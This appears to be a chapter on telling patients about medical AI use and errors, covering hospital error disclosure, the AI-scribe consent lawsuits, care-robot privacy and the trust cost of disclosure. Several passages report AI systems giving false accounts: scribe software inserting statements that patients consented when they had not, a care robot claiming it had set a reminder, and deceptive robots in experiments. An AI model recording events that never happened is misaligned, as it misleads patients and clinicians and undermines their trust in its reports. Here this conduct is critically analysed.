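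The duty binds the organisation that provides the care but not the company that makes its software. A company that discovers a fault must report serious incidents to the device regulator, and the hospital can tell patients only what the company passes on. Enforcement has also been light. In the first prosecution, in 2020, a court ordered the NHS trust in Plymouth to pay £12,565, including costs, for failing to promptly explain and apologise for what had happened to a 91-year-old woman who died after an endoscopy. The sum is trivial for a hospital, although the publicity may have been a stronger deterrent.

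### Hospitals that admit errors and offer compensation

In 2001, the University of Michigan's hospitals began admitting errors without waiting for a lawsuit. When a patient suffers an unexpected injury, the hospital investigates and explains what it finds. If the care was unreasonable, it apologises and offers compensation. If it considers the care reasonable, it explains why and defends its staff in court if necessary.

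Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) compared claims before and after the change, using records from 1995 to 2007:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient encounters (monthly average) | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient encounters (monthly average) | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

Spending on compensation and legal fees fell by more than half. The drop can't all be attributed to the programme, because malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan in the later years of the study. A 2018 study by Kachalia and colleagues is better evidence, since it compared four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted such programmes with similar hospitals that did not. Claims and defence costs improved at some of the four, and liability did not worsen at any.

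A weakness of these programmes is that the hospital judges its own care and then negotiates with an injured person who may not know how much compensation the injury warrants. Patients should therefore have a lawyer before they accept an offer, and good programmes encourage this.

AI makes the Michigan approach harder to follow. A hospital can interview a surgeon who makes a mistake and read her notes, but when software fails, the maker may hold the logs, and its contract with the hospital may restrict what the hospital can disclose. Before buying the product, a hospital could insist on access to the records of any injury and the right to share them with the patient. It could also compensate the patient first and argue with the maker later about who should pay, so that the patient does not wait years while they blame each other.

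### The fear of liability

Many doctors and companies stay silent because they expect an admission to bring a lawsuit. This fear has some basis. Russell Localio and colleagues (1991) identified 280 patients injured by negligence in New York hospitals, only eight of whom had filed a malpractice claim. Some of the others presumably never learned of the mistake, so telling them would give more people a reason to sue. David Studdert and colleagues (2007) modelled the effect and concluded that routine disclosure was much more likely to increase litigation than to reduce it.

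Experience in Michigan and Massachusetts suggests that this forecast was too pessimistic for hospitals that combine disclosure with an investigation and an offer of compensation. Some patients sue because they have no other way to find out what happened, and they no longer have that reason if the hospital has already told them.

An apology alone does less to protect doctors from lawsuits. Many American states stop lawyers from using a doctor's apology as evidence in court, but Benjamin McMichael and colleagues (2019) found that these laws did not reduce lawsuits. The laws seemed to increase lawsuits against doctors who don't perform surgery, perhaps because the apology alerted patients to an error without offering them anything. In England and Wales, an apology is not in itself an admission of negligence.

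There is much less evidence about AI. In a study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025), mock jurors were more likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing an abnormality on a scan if an AI system had flagged it. This gives a doctor who overrules software a motive to keep quiet about the disagreement, though jurors were more lenient when told how often the system raised false alarms. No published study has compared claims at hospitals that do and don't disclose AI errors.

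Even if telling patients about failures did cost more, the argument for silence would be weak. Most of the extra claims would come from people who were injured by negligence and would otherwise have paid for the damage themselves. These patients also need the information for their treatment, since a doctor who doesn't know why a patient had a stroke may give her the wrong advice about her next operation.

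### What to tell the patient

Imagine that a man arrives at a hospital with a headache and a weak arm. Software that sorts head scans by urgency marks his as routine, and a radiologist finds the bleeding in his brain five hours later. His doctor might tell him:

"Your scan showed bleeding, and we should have read it sooner. The software we use to sort scans marked yours as routine, and none of us checked it for five hours. I'm sorry. The delay may have made your arm worse, but we don't know yet. We've kept the records and told the company that makes the software. I'll come back on Thursday to tell you what we've found, and you can have our report."

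This explanation describes what happened to the patient before it mentions the technology. It covers what both the software and the staff did, because "the computer got it wrong" would leave out the people who decided to rely on it. It separates what the hospital knows from what it doesn't, and includes a date when he can expect to learn more. The written report should name the product and version, say whether the hospital or the maker has notified the regulator, and disclose any payments from the maker to the staff involved. It should also explain how he can ask for compensation and get independent advice.

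The hospital should speak to the patient within a day or so, even though the investigation may take months. Waiting for a full technical explanation could delay the conversation indefinitely, since even the model's maker may be unable to explain why it misjudged a particular scan. The patient can decide about his care and seek advice without that explanation.

Software repeats its mistakes, so other patients may be affected too. The hospital should recheck other scans that the same version marked as routine and contact anyone whose care might change, which is rarely necessary after a surgeon's slip.

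Hospitals don't need to tell patients about every wrong output. If a radiologist corrects "basilar" to "basal" in an AI draft, a letter about it would only worry the patient. A sensible rule is to tell patients about errors that harmed them, changed their care or could still do either. Staff should report the errors they catch to the maker, because the next radiologist may miss them. Hospitals shouldn't choose their wording by how much trust it preserves, since the apology that preserved the most trust in the driving experiment concealed the deception.

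A company that finds an error in published research can similarly leave the model's original words in place, mark the mistake, date the correction and credit the person who found it. It should also correct every document that contains the error, because a doctor deciding whether to trust the model may read the paper and never see the blog post.

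## A lawsuit over an AI note-taker and patient consent

Jose Saucedo, a patient in San Diego, says he found out from his medical notes that an AI scribe had recorded his appointment. According to the notes, someone had told him about the recording and he had agreed to it, but he says neither happened. In November 2025, he sued Sharp HealthCare, the health system that runs the clinic. In Danaher's terms, he accuses Sharp of hidden state deception, because a phone on a doctor's desk gives no sign that it is recording.

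### The claims against Sharp and Sutter

De Marco summarises the complaint in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*. Sharp began using a scribe from the company Abridge in April 2025, and Saucedo's appointment was in July. He says the clinic apologised when he contacted it, confirmed the recording and told him the file could stay on Abridge's servers for about a month before deletion. His lawyers estimate that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. He wants damages, corrected records and a court order against using the scribe without proper consent.

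Sisson reports in *Does AI belong in the exam room?* that Sharp replied that patient safety and privacy are its "top priorities" and that it can't comment on pending litigation. California law allows damages of $5,000 per violation, so one violation for each of 100,000 patients would cost $500 million.

On 8 April 2026, three other patients sued Sutter Health and MemorialCare, two more Californian health systems, in federal court over the same scribe. In Potter Handy's *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), they allege that nobody clearly told them that an AI system would record their appointments or that the audio would leave the clinic. Developments Today's *A fast-growing clinical AI tool faces a legal test* quotes Sutter's reply that it evaluates its technology carefully and uses it lawfully. MemorialCare declined to comment. The law-firm blog Alston Privacy notes that the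 patients did not sue Abridge.

Both cases are still pending and the allegations are unproven, according to Reynolds (2026) in *Most medical groups get patient consent for AI scribes*.

The hospitals have a plausible answer to part of the second complaint. California's medical confidentiality act lets providers share information with companies that process medical data for them, so sending audio to a vendor may be lawful. Federal wiretap law generally lets people record conversations they take part in, unless they do so to commit a crime or another legal wrong. But California's recording law requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before it is recorded, even if the audio never leaves the room. The cases will probably depend on what staff told patients, and on whether a general privacy notice at registration counts as asking for consent.

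Similar lawsuits are spreading. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reports one under Pennsylvania's wiretap law. *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, 2026) describes another against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio, where a parent alleges that Abridge used recordings of appointments to improve its products. The hospital strongly disputes the claims.

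### From the microphone to the medical record

*Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* describes how a scribe is supposed to work. The clinician gets consent from everyone in the room, presses a record button in a phone app and stops the recording at the end of the visit. A draft note usually appears in less than a minute. With Abridge's scribe, according to the Sutter complaint, the audio goes to outside servers in between, where software turns it into text and drafts the note. A patient could have a say at each stage:

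| Stage | What happens | What the patient could do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the visit | The clinic sends an explanation of the scribe | Ask questions, or refuse, so that staff leave the scribe off |
| Start of the visit | The doctor asks everyone present, then presses record | Say no, or agree to only part of the visit |
| Conversation | The microphone picks up whatever anyone says | Ask the doctor to pause or stop |
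| Vendor's servers | Software transcribes the audio and drafts a note | Ask who can hear the audio and how long the vendor keeps it, and request deletion |
| Draft note | The doctor corrects and signs the draft | Ask the doctor to read it out or leave out a remark |
| Medical record | The signed note appears in the patient's online account | Read it and ask for corrections |

Saucedo says he learned of the recording only at the last stage. Refusing protects a patient best before the recording starts, because deleting the audio doesn't remove what the doctor has already copied into the note.

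Deleting the audio also destroys the evidence a patient would need to prove that the note misquotes her, and she may not read the note within a month. Even if the audio still exists, she may not be able to get it. AMA's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports that a Washington judge considered such audio administrative and similar to handwritten notes. The comparison has some force, since both help a doctor write the final record, but a recording also includes speech the doctor didn't choose to write down, such as what a patient whispers to her husband.

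American patients have a federal right to see and amend their medical records. Thompson Coburn's *Compliance considerations and practical guidance for deploying AI scribes in healthcare* advises providers to state in their policies whether recordings and draft transcripts count as part of those records.

Even complete audio might not settle whether Saucedo agreed. A doctor who follows the rules asks before pressing record, so the recording doesn't include the question. Doctors could solve this by asking again once the recording has started: "You've just agreed that I can record this. Is that right?"

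### How a false consent gets into a chart

Saucedo alleges that Abridge's software automatically added statements that patients "were advised" of the recording and "consented". No court has tested this claim, but Reynolds reports that some record templates and scribe tools insert such text by default.

Someone writes the consent statement once, assuming that doctors will always ask. The Cumming School of Medicine in Calgary, for example, offers a suggested consent script with a matching statement for the chart. The statement is true if the doctor has used the script and the patient has agreed. If software inserts it automatically, it also appears when a rushed doctor forgets to ask. The doctor then checks the draft for wrong doses and missing symptoms but skips over the consent statement, which looks the same in every note.

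Suppose a clinic's doctors see 10,000 patients a month and forget to ask 500 of them for consent. If default text records consent in every chart, a manager who audits all 10,000 finds nothing wrong. Without the default text, the manager finds 500 blanks and knows there is a problem.

This can happen without anyone intending to deceive, but a doctor signs each note and a hospital chose the template. Like the care robot's claim that it had set a reminder, the sentence reports an event that did not take place. The remedy is similar too. Software should add the sentence only after the doctor has recorded the patient's answer, the time and who else was present. Requiring the doctor to tick a box before closing the note would not solve the problem, because people tick such boxes without reading them.

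The Medical Group Management Association (MGMA), an American trade body, advises practices to turn off default consent text and check a sample of notes against what happened in the visit. Auditors should ask patients as well as doctors, because doctors may describe what they usually do rather than what they did in that visit.

A false record of consent also puts a patient who complains at a disadvantage, because the hospital can point to a note from the day of the visit. But if every chart contains the same automatic sentence, that sentence doesn't show that any particular patient agreed.

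### What American law requires

Whether a doctor must ask for consent depends on the state. Reynolds cites a May 2026 count in *NEJM AI*, a medical journal, in which 34 states require only one party to a conversation to consent, while 16 require everyone's consent or mix the two rules. Oregon, for example, has stricter rules for in-person conversations than for telephone calls.

In a one-party state, the doctor's own consent is enough to record a visit, because the doctor is a party to the conversation. New York generally follows this rule, and according to CHCANYS's *Summary of Research Related to Use of Ambient Intelligence Tools* (2025), the state had no law specifically on ambient scribes. Recording without telling the patient could break California's recording law. Video appointments complicate matters because the doctor and patient may be in different states. In 2006, California's Supreme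 Court held that the state's law protected Californians whose calls a brokerage had recorded in Georgia.

Few states have written rules for AI scribes. Rhode Island passed a law in June 2026 that requires providers to tell patients when AI is documenting a visit and let them opt out. Since August 2026, Louisiana has required clinicians to announce the recording aloud before it starts. The law does not require consent, so practices have to decide what to do if a patient objects. The MGMA suggests that groups working in several states consider following the strictest rule that applies to them.

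Gerke and Simon (2025), in *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies' Influences*, argue that informed consent law probably doesn't cover a tool that only writes notes, because the law applies to treatments and procedures. They think doctors' ethical duty to tell patients is broader than their legal duty.

Consent to a recording also doesn't cover every later use of it. Gerke and Simon describe a chiropractor whose patients had signed forms allowing him to record them for medical purposes. He used the recordings to teach other chiropractors how to sell long courses of treatment, and a court convicted him under the federal wiretap law. By the same reasoning, a patient who agrees to an AI scribe so that her doctor can write a note has not agreed to let the vendor train its models on her voice.

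### Asking so that a patient can refuse

In a December 2026 MGMA poll of 318 medical group leaders, 72 percent said their practices got patients' consent for scribes, 12 percent said they did not, and 4 percent were unsure. The rest did not use scribes. These figures reflect what the leaders believe, and one of them admitted that "in practice, not everyone does get consent".

Other San Diego providers told Sisson how they ask for consent. UC San Diego Health requires written consent once a year, plus spoken consent from everyone in the room at each visit. Kaiser Permanente's procedure also covers people who accompany the patient. Abridge suggests that doctors mention "a tool that records our conversation to help me write my clinical note", explain that it lets them pay more attention to the patient, and ask if that is okay.

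This script is short and honest about the recording, which is probably what matters most to many patients, but it leaves out that the audio goes to another company. Reynolds cites a study at NYU Langone in which 81.6 percent of patients agreed to AI documentation after hearing basic information, but only 55.3 percent agreed after hearing details about the AI, data storage and corporate involvement. If the difference holds in ordinary clinics, about a third of the patients who agree to a short request would refuse after a fuller explanation. A long explanation can frighten people about small risks, so the patients who refuse aren't necessarily choosing more wisely. But a hospital can't claim that patients have accepted an arrangement if many of them would refuse it once they understood it.

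Doctors may not understand what happens to the data either. In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, many physicians reported struggling to answer patients' concerns about where it goes and who can see it. *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* recommends informing patients before the visit and again just before the recording starts. It also suggests letting patients accept the scribe for routine visits and refuse it for mental health assessments.

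None of this helps if refusing is awkward. Gerke and Simon describe a hypothetical patient, XY, who wants to ask whether cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms are causing new symptoms. XY refuses the scribe on the form, which states that refusing won't affect care. At the clinic, an assistant remarks that "most patients consent", and the doctor says she relies on the technology and asks what the concern is. XY gives in and consents. When the doctor later asks if there are any other questions, XY says no, so the doctor never hears about the drugs.

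To avoid this, a doctor needs another way to write the note and should offer it first: "I can record this or type it myself. Which would you prefer?" Asking takes a few seconds, and the time scribes save is too small to justify pressing a reluctant patient. Alston Privacy cites a study in which scribes saved a median of 2.6 minutes per appointment. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* compares more than 1,800 clinicians who used scribes with 6,770 who did not, and reports no significant difference in record-keeping outside working hours.

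### Robots that must see and hear to work

A patient can refuse an AI note-taker and still see the doctor, but refusing a robot's sensors is harder. A robot that walks patients to lunch needs its cameras to avoid running into people, and one that responds to its name has to keep listening for it.

A robot doesn't always need to keep what it senses. To avoid a trolley, it needs to know the trolley's position for a second or two, but it doesn't need to store a picture of the corridor, send it to the manufacturer or let an employee look at it. A care home should ask the patient about each of these separately. If a form asks only whether the patient accepts "the robot's cameras", someone who wants help with walking has to agree to everything else as well.

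People who sign an agreement to be recorded can still feel misled about who sees the images. In 2022, Eileen Guo reported in *MIT Technology Review* that images from test versions of the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, including one of a woman on the toilet, had reached social media. Workers in Venezuela who labeled the images for training AI had posted them. The manufacturer, iRobot, said that the testers had agreed to the recording and that the machines carried a sticker about it. Some testers later told Guo that they felt misled. They knew that the robot was filming but had not expected strangers to look at the pictures.

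A care robot sees more private moments than a vacuum cleaner does, because its users may need help washing and dressing. In the survey that included Maria's robot, respondents strongly disapproved of secret filming.

### Patients who can't agree and people nobody asked

In *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation*, a junior doctor pointed out that some patients on a ward can't consent to an AI scribe, for example because they have dementia or delirium. The simplest answer is for staff to leave the scribe off and write these patients' notes by hand. This takes staff some extra time, but the patients lose nothing by it.

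A patient who goes without a robot may lose something useful, such as an alarm after a fall. A relative with legal authority can then decide, preferably based on what the patient used to think about cameras and strangers. But a relative's permission doesn't inform the patient, who can still object. Suppose a man's daughter agrees to a bedside robot, and every evening he hangs a towel over its camera. He may be unable to explain what the robot does with the images, but he is clearly refusing to let it watch him. Staff should not simply take the towel away each night. A pressure mat beside the bed would alert them when he gets up, without filming him.

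Visitors and roommates have the opposite problem, because they can decide for themselves but nobody asks them. In a room with two beds, one patient's agreement can't cover the other's conversations, which a microphone can pick up through a curtain. If the roommate refuses, the home could keep the robot out of the room or switch off its microphone there. A notice on the door would tell most visitors about the robot, but it wouldn't help the roommate, who can't leave.

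One-party recording laws may still protect these people. In New York, a doctor's consent makes a recording lawful because the doctor takes part in the conversation. If a robot records two visitors talking while the patient sleeps, neither visitor has agreed to be recorded. A care home that stored such audio could be eavesdropping even in a one-party state.

### Human operators behind the machine

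Some patients who think they are alone with a machine have a person watching or listening through it. The dementia focus group mentioned at the start considered hidden human control deceptive. One practical reason to agree is that patients may undress or complain about a nurse in front of a robot but not in front of a stranger.

People have often reviewed the recordings that AI products make. Gerke and Simon note that recordings and draft notes from early AI scribes typically went to an outside company for human review, a step that newer versions skip. In 2019, the *Guardian* reported that contractors checking recordings from Apple's voice assistant Siri regularly heard confidential medical information.

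Human operators can make a robot safer by freeing it when it gets stuck or noticing that a patient looks ill. This is a good reason to use operators, but it doesn't justify hiding them. When the robot maker 1X opened orders for its home robot Neo in October 2025, it disclosed that remote staff would guide the robot through chores it had not learned. Owners would approve the sessions and could put areas of the home off limits.

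In care, a general notice that "a person may sometimes assist the robot" isn't enough, because the patient can't tell when it applies. Before anyone can see through the camera, the robot should ask the patient: "Anna from the support team would like to look through my camera to help me. Is that all right?" If the patient says no, Anna doesn't get access to the camera. A patient could agree in advance to let an operator look immediately in an emergency, such as a fall, and staff should tell the patient afterwards whenever this has happened.

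### Recording lights, local processing and repeated consent

A recording light is the cheapest safeguard, but people often miss it. Rebecca Portnoff and colleagues (2015) tested the small light beside a laptop's camera. Only 45 percent of participants noticed it while working on the computer, and 5 percent noticed it while doing a paper task in front of the computer. A larger signal on the screen raised those figures to 93 and 59 percent. A patient in bed, perhaps without her glasses, may be less likely to notice either signal.

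A camera's indicator light can also be wrong, as Matthew Brocker and Stephen Checkoway (2014) showed by using software to switch on the camera in some older MacBooks while the light stayed off. The maker of a care robot should therefore wire the light to the camera's power supply, so that the camera can't run without it. Even then, a patient learns very little from the light if it is on all day because the robot always uses its camera. A separate signal for storing or sending images would be more useful, and a shutter that the patient can close is better still, because she can see that it covers the lens.

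Processing data on the device leaves less to disclose. A robot could detect a fall with its own software, send the nurse an alert and discard the images. Conversation is harder to process locally, because a robot such as Pepper has to send speech to a language model elsewhere. A local system also leaves investigators with less evidence if the robot injures someone, unless it keeps a short, protected record. Even if an AI scribe saved its audio only on the doctor's phone, California's recording law would still require the patient's consent.

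A patient's consent to an AI scribe can change during a visit. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* reports that patients may ask doctors to switch the scribe off partway through, or hesitate when the conversation turns to mental or sexual health. It suggests that doctor and patient keep negotiating consent, and that the scribe have a visible pause control.

A robot that lives with a patient can't ask permission every time it looks at her, because she would soon say yes without listening, as people do with website cookie notices. It makes more sense to ask when something changes, such as when a new roommate arrives, her memory gets worse, or a nurse is about to help her wash. Software updates should count as changes too, since a patient who agreed to a robot that leads exercises may not have agreed to have it send her conversations to a language model.

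## Telling patients that AI was used, and the cost in trust

Patients may notice an AI scribe because it needs a microphone in the room, but they have no such clue when software reads a scan before the radiologist does or drafts a message that the doctor signs. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults, in which only 16 percent said that a healthcare provider had used AI in their care, 37 percent said none had, and 46 percent were not sure. *Disclosure Without Control* (Ashoo, 2026) compares this with an American Medical Association survey in which 81 percent of physicians used AI in their practices. Many patients are probably mistaken about their own care, although the 81 percent figure includes 9 percent who were unsure which uses their practices had adopted, and a doctor who uses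 AI doesn't necessarily use it for every patient.

Doctors could simply tell them. Several experiments suggest that patients think less of those who do.

### Advertisements for doctors who use AI

In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, Reis, Choi and colleagues (2026) showed 1,030 American adults three advertisements for invented family doctors and asked what they thought of them, supposedly for market research. Some participants read that the doctors used AI for diagnosis and therapy, and the others read that the doctors never did.

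People rated the doctors who used AI as less warm and less competent. They were also less willing to book an appointment, follow the doctor's treatment plan or recommend the doctor to a friend. The statement about AI accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in willingness to book, 5 percent for competence, 4 percent for warmth and 1 percent for how much people would pay. By a rough conversion, if one person were picked at random from each group, the person who had read that the doctor "never" used AI would be more willing to book about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the statement made no difference.

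The doctor's sex, age and race had no reliable effect on this penalty, but the participant's age seemed to matter. Participants under 45 reacted more strongly on every measure except the wish for a second opinion. Reis and colleagues suggest younger people may know more about AI's faults because they are more familiar with it. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating, but the result gives hospitals little reason to expect the problem to disappear with the next generation of patients.

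The experiment is hard to apply to hospitals because it compared doctors who use AI with doctors who never do, whereas a hospital would normally be choosing between telling patients about AI and saying nothing. A promise never to use AI may itself attract people. *Public reactions to AI use by physicians* reports an earlier experiment, by some of the same researchers, in which the comparison advertisements didn't mention AI. Doctors who disclosed AI use still got lower ratings, whether they used it for administration, diagnosis or therapy, so the penalty doesn't depend entirely on the promise. It may still be larger in an advertisement than in a clinic, because participants knew almost nothing else about the doctor.

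### The Duke survey of drafted replies

A survey at Duke University more closely matched the hospital's choice. In late 2023, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, asked members of a patient advisory committee to imagine writing to their doctor about a prescription refill, a side effect or a possible cancer on a scan. The 1,455 respondents each rated replies written by either a doctor or GPT-3.5. Each reply was labeled as written by a person, labeled as written by AI, or left unlabeled. Some labels were deliberately wrong, so that the researchers could separate the effect of the text from the effect of the label.

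On a five-point scale, people were 0.30 points more satisfied with the AI's replies, which tended to be longer and more detailed. An AI label lowered satisfaction by 0.09 points compared with no label, and by 0.13 points compared with a label naming a human author. 78 percent of people were satisfied with replies labelled as AI, and 81 percent with unlabelled ones.

The notice therefore lowered satisfaction much less than the AI text raised it. The researchers found no sign that the two effects depended on each other, so an AI draft with an honest notice should score about 0.21 points higher than a doctor's reply without one. A hospital can tell patients that it uses AI drafts and still expect them to be more satisfied.

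People were about equally satisfied whether the label named a human author or there was no label. Cavalier and colleagues suggest that patients assume a person wrote the reply unless told otherwise. If so, patients who aren't told that AI drafted a reply are left with the same false belief as patients who are told their doctor wrote it.

The respondents were older, better educated and more often white than the rest of the committee, and they were judging imaginary messages. The study's physicians had also checked the AI text for accuracy, which made it look better than it would have unchecked.

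### The Koko episode

Koko is an online service where people describe their troubles anonymously and volunteers write back. In January 2023 its co-founder, Rob Morris, announced on Twitter that about 4,000 people had received messages written with help from GPT-3. Volunteers could send, edit or ignore the model's drafts. Morris said that recipients rated these messages higher than ones people wrote alone, and that response times fell by half. But "once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine, it didn't work", he wrote, and Koko withdrew the feature. He thought simulated empathy felt empty.

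Many readers accused Koko of experimenting on distressed people without their consent. Morris replied that they had misunderstood him, that volunteers had chosen to use the tool and that recipients saw a note saying a bot had helped. His reply answers part of the accusation, but if recipients had already seen that note, it is less clear what they later "learned". Koko did not publish ratings from before and after disclosure, so the episode is only an anecdote about disclosure reducing trust, and the Duke survey is much better evidence.

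Telling patients that AI was used might reduce their trust more when the message expresses sympathy, because "I'm so sorry you're going through this" means less if nobody was sorry. Instructions for taking a tablet are equally useful whoever wrote them. In the Duke survey, an AI label did no more damage to a message about possible cancer than to one about a refill, but the respondents knew that they did not have cancer, so patients who might really have it could react differently.

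### Experiments in which openness helped

*AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes a Penn State experiment in which 135 adults had an online therapy session with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. Dr. Alex openly asked an AI system for a second opinion. Participants found the doctor's assessment more credible when the AI agreed, but when it disagreed, they perceived more medical uncertainty and thought the doctor lazier.

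It is reasonable for a patient to feel less certain when her doctor and the AI disagree, and she may want to know about the disagreement before she accepts treatment. It is unfair to call the doctor lazy, since a lazy doctor would be unlikely to ask for a second opinion. A clinic that noticed these reactions might mention the AI only when it agreed with the doctor. Each statement would be true, but patients would come to think that the AI always agreed.

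Details about the system can also increase trust. Wighton (2026), in *Medical AI*, reports a survey experiment in which 3,000 American adults judged imaginary appointments that differed in several features at once. The AI's performance mattered most. People also had more trust when a clinician was present, when someone oversaw the system and when they learned that its training data were representative. The appointments involved AI, so the result doesn't show that disclosing its use leads to more trust than not disclosing it. It does suggest that hospitals disclosing AI use should also say how well the system performs and who checks it.

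The doctor's wording also matters, and experiments may have made disclosure look worse by scripting it badly. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, which reports two experiments with written scenarios, acknowledges that the way its fictional physician introduced the AI could have lowered the ratings.

### What silence gains until patients find out

A practice that chooses to tell patients it uses AI may lose some of them to one that uses the same software without telling them. This is an argument for requiring every practice to disclose, because an honest practice would then not lose patients to competitors that stay silent.

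Not telling patients is also risky, because they may find out. A notice did so little harm in the Duke survey that even a small chance of discovery could make silence the worse choice, though no study has measured how much discovery harms a hospital. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments on AI disclosure, mostly about workplaces and classrooms. People who admitted using AI were trusted less than those who said nothing, but people exposed by someone else were trusted least. This fits the experiments on robots that lie, in which concealment helps only while it goes undetected.

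Hospitals don't control how likely patients are to find out that AI was used. MHAOnline's *Patients Not Told AI Drafted Messages From Their Doctors* relays *New York Times* reporting that an AI function in MyChart, a widely used patient portal, was writing more than a million draft replies a month for over 150 health systems and medical offices. Officials at several of them admitted that they didn't tell patients. One newspaper article can inform patients of many hospitals at once, including those who would never have suspected that AI was used.

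### The case for not telling

Clinicians who don't tell patients about AI often say that it is one tool among many. Karyn Baum, an internist who led the introduction of an AI tool at the Minnesota health system M Health Fairview, said she didn't bring it up with patients, just as she wouldn't tell them that an X-ray had decided they could go home. In *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025), the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello and colleagues take this comparison seriously, because doctors rarely mention the software that reads electrocardiograms. But the legal test for informed consent is whether a fact would matter to a reasonable patient's decision, and surveys suggest that the use of AI might.

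In the Pew survey, 72 percent of respondents said it was extremely or very important that providers tell them about AI use. When Yam and colleagues asked about particular tasks, about 80 percent wanted to know if AI analysed scans, made diagnoses or explained lab results, 72 percent if it took notes, and 56 percent if it scheduled appointments. But patients can want to know about a use of AI that wouldn't affect their decisions. Few people would refuse an appointment because software had picked the time, and a hospital that announced every such use would teach patients to ignore its notices.

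A related defence is that notices cause needless worry. At UC San Diego Health, which uses the same kind of drafting tool, some members of the AI governance committee raised this concern and pointed out that clinicians already use other shortcuts in their writing. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they're using AI?*, the committee still decided to tell patients because it thought they might notice AI-assisted replies anyway. The small drop in satisfaction at Duke is evidence that a short notice doesn't alarm many people.

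In AITEC Podcast's *When Your Doctor Uses AI*, the bioethicist Joshua Hatherley disputes four common arguments for an obligation to disclose the use of AI. In his published article, he adds that compulsory disclosure could harm patients by giving providers a way to avoid blame. A hospital whose AI missed a tumour might argue that the patient knew about the software and chose to come anyway. Character.AI's use of its disclaimers suggests that this danger is real, but the remedy is to stop notices from working as waivers. A patient who doesn't know that AI was involved is less able to hold anyone responsible for its mistakes.

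Some writers argue that once AI becomes standard practice, patients consent to it implicitly. Bioethics Today's *AI, Informed Consent, and Fallacious Reasoning* replies that the standard rests largely on unethical uses of AI. The reply is persuasive wherever AI became routine without patients' knowledge, since people can't implicitly consent to something they don't know about.

### Where to draw the line

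Hospital leaders have not agreed on whether to tell patients that AI was used. *Should hospitals tell patients when AI is involved in their care?* (Bruce, September 2026) presents a debate between Mass General Brigham's chief health information officer, the chief executive of the virtual-care company K Health and a cardiologist from ARPA-H, a federal agency that funds health research. Fera, a specialist quoted in TechTarget's *Health IT pros talk AI transparency in the patient experience*, wants "100% disclosure".

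American law currently requires much less than that. Sara Gerke, one of the lawyers who wrote about the hypothetical patient XY, says in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025) that informed consent doesn't necessarily require doctors to tell patients that they used AI in most cases. She favours "proportionate transparency".

Others have tried to define what disclosure would be proportionate. Kusterbeck, writing for Relias Media, reports criteria based on how independently the tool acts, whether it would change the patient's treatment and how much clinical risk it adds. Under them, a tool that only gives clinicians useful information may need no notice, while one that makes decisions by itself needs formal consent. *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (2026), a student Note in the *Michigan Law Review*, would require doctors to acknowledge AI once it becomes a "meaningful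 participant" in a diagnosis or treatment decision. It points out that courts already treat a change of surgeon or a trainee's participation as relevant to patients. The proposal would not give patients a right to a technical explanation or to care without AI.

Both proposals work better for scans than for messages. If AI drafts a kind reply that doesn't affect treatment, neither proposal gives a strong reason to disclose the AI's role, yet the patient may still believe that her doctor wrote the reply. Who wrote the message is a separate question from clinical risk, and a notice about it takes one line.

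### California's AB 3030

California has regulated messages directly since January 2025. AB 3030 applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to produce communications about a patient's clinical information. Messages about scheduling or billing don't count. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489* (2025), an analysis of the later bill on false licences, summarises where the notice must go:

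| Communication | Notice that AI generated it |
|---|---|
| Letter or email | Prominently at the beginning |
| Continuous online chat | On display throughout |
| Audio | Spoken at the start and the end |
| Video | On display throughout |

The communication must also include clear instructions for reaching a human provider or another appropriate person. The law doesn't fix the exact words.

AB 3030 requires no notice if a licensed or certified human provider has "read and reviewed" the communication. If a clinic's chatbot explains a potassium result directly to a patient, it has to display the notice throughout the conversation. If a doctor reads and approves the chatbot's text first, the patient may receive the same words without a notice. AB 3030 also doesn't apply if AI reads a scan and the doctor writes to the patient herself, because it covers AI-generated communications and not the decisions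 behind them.

There is a good case for the exemption. A doctor who reads and adopts a draft takes responsibility for it, as she would for a letter a human assistant had prepared. The exemption also rewards clinics for having someone check the text, which protects patients better than a notice on an unchecked message.

By contrast, since September 2025 Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis both to review its output and to tell the patient they used it.

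### How carefully clinicians check the drafts

The exemption assumes that a review catches mistakes. Some encouraging evidence suggests that clinicians don't simply approve every draft they see. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that clinicians in real clinics used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a pilot in which 162 clinicians and pharmacists used 20 percent of drafts on average.

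At that rate, a million drafts a month would still produce about 200,000 replies, and their safety depends on what the clinician noticed. The pilot measured use and time but not missed errors. Joshua Biro and colleagues (2025) counted those in a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors answered patients' messages with the help of AI drafts. Four of the drafts contained deliberate errors. On average, the doctors missed about two thirds of the errors, and they sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unchanged.

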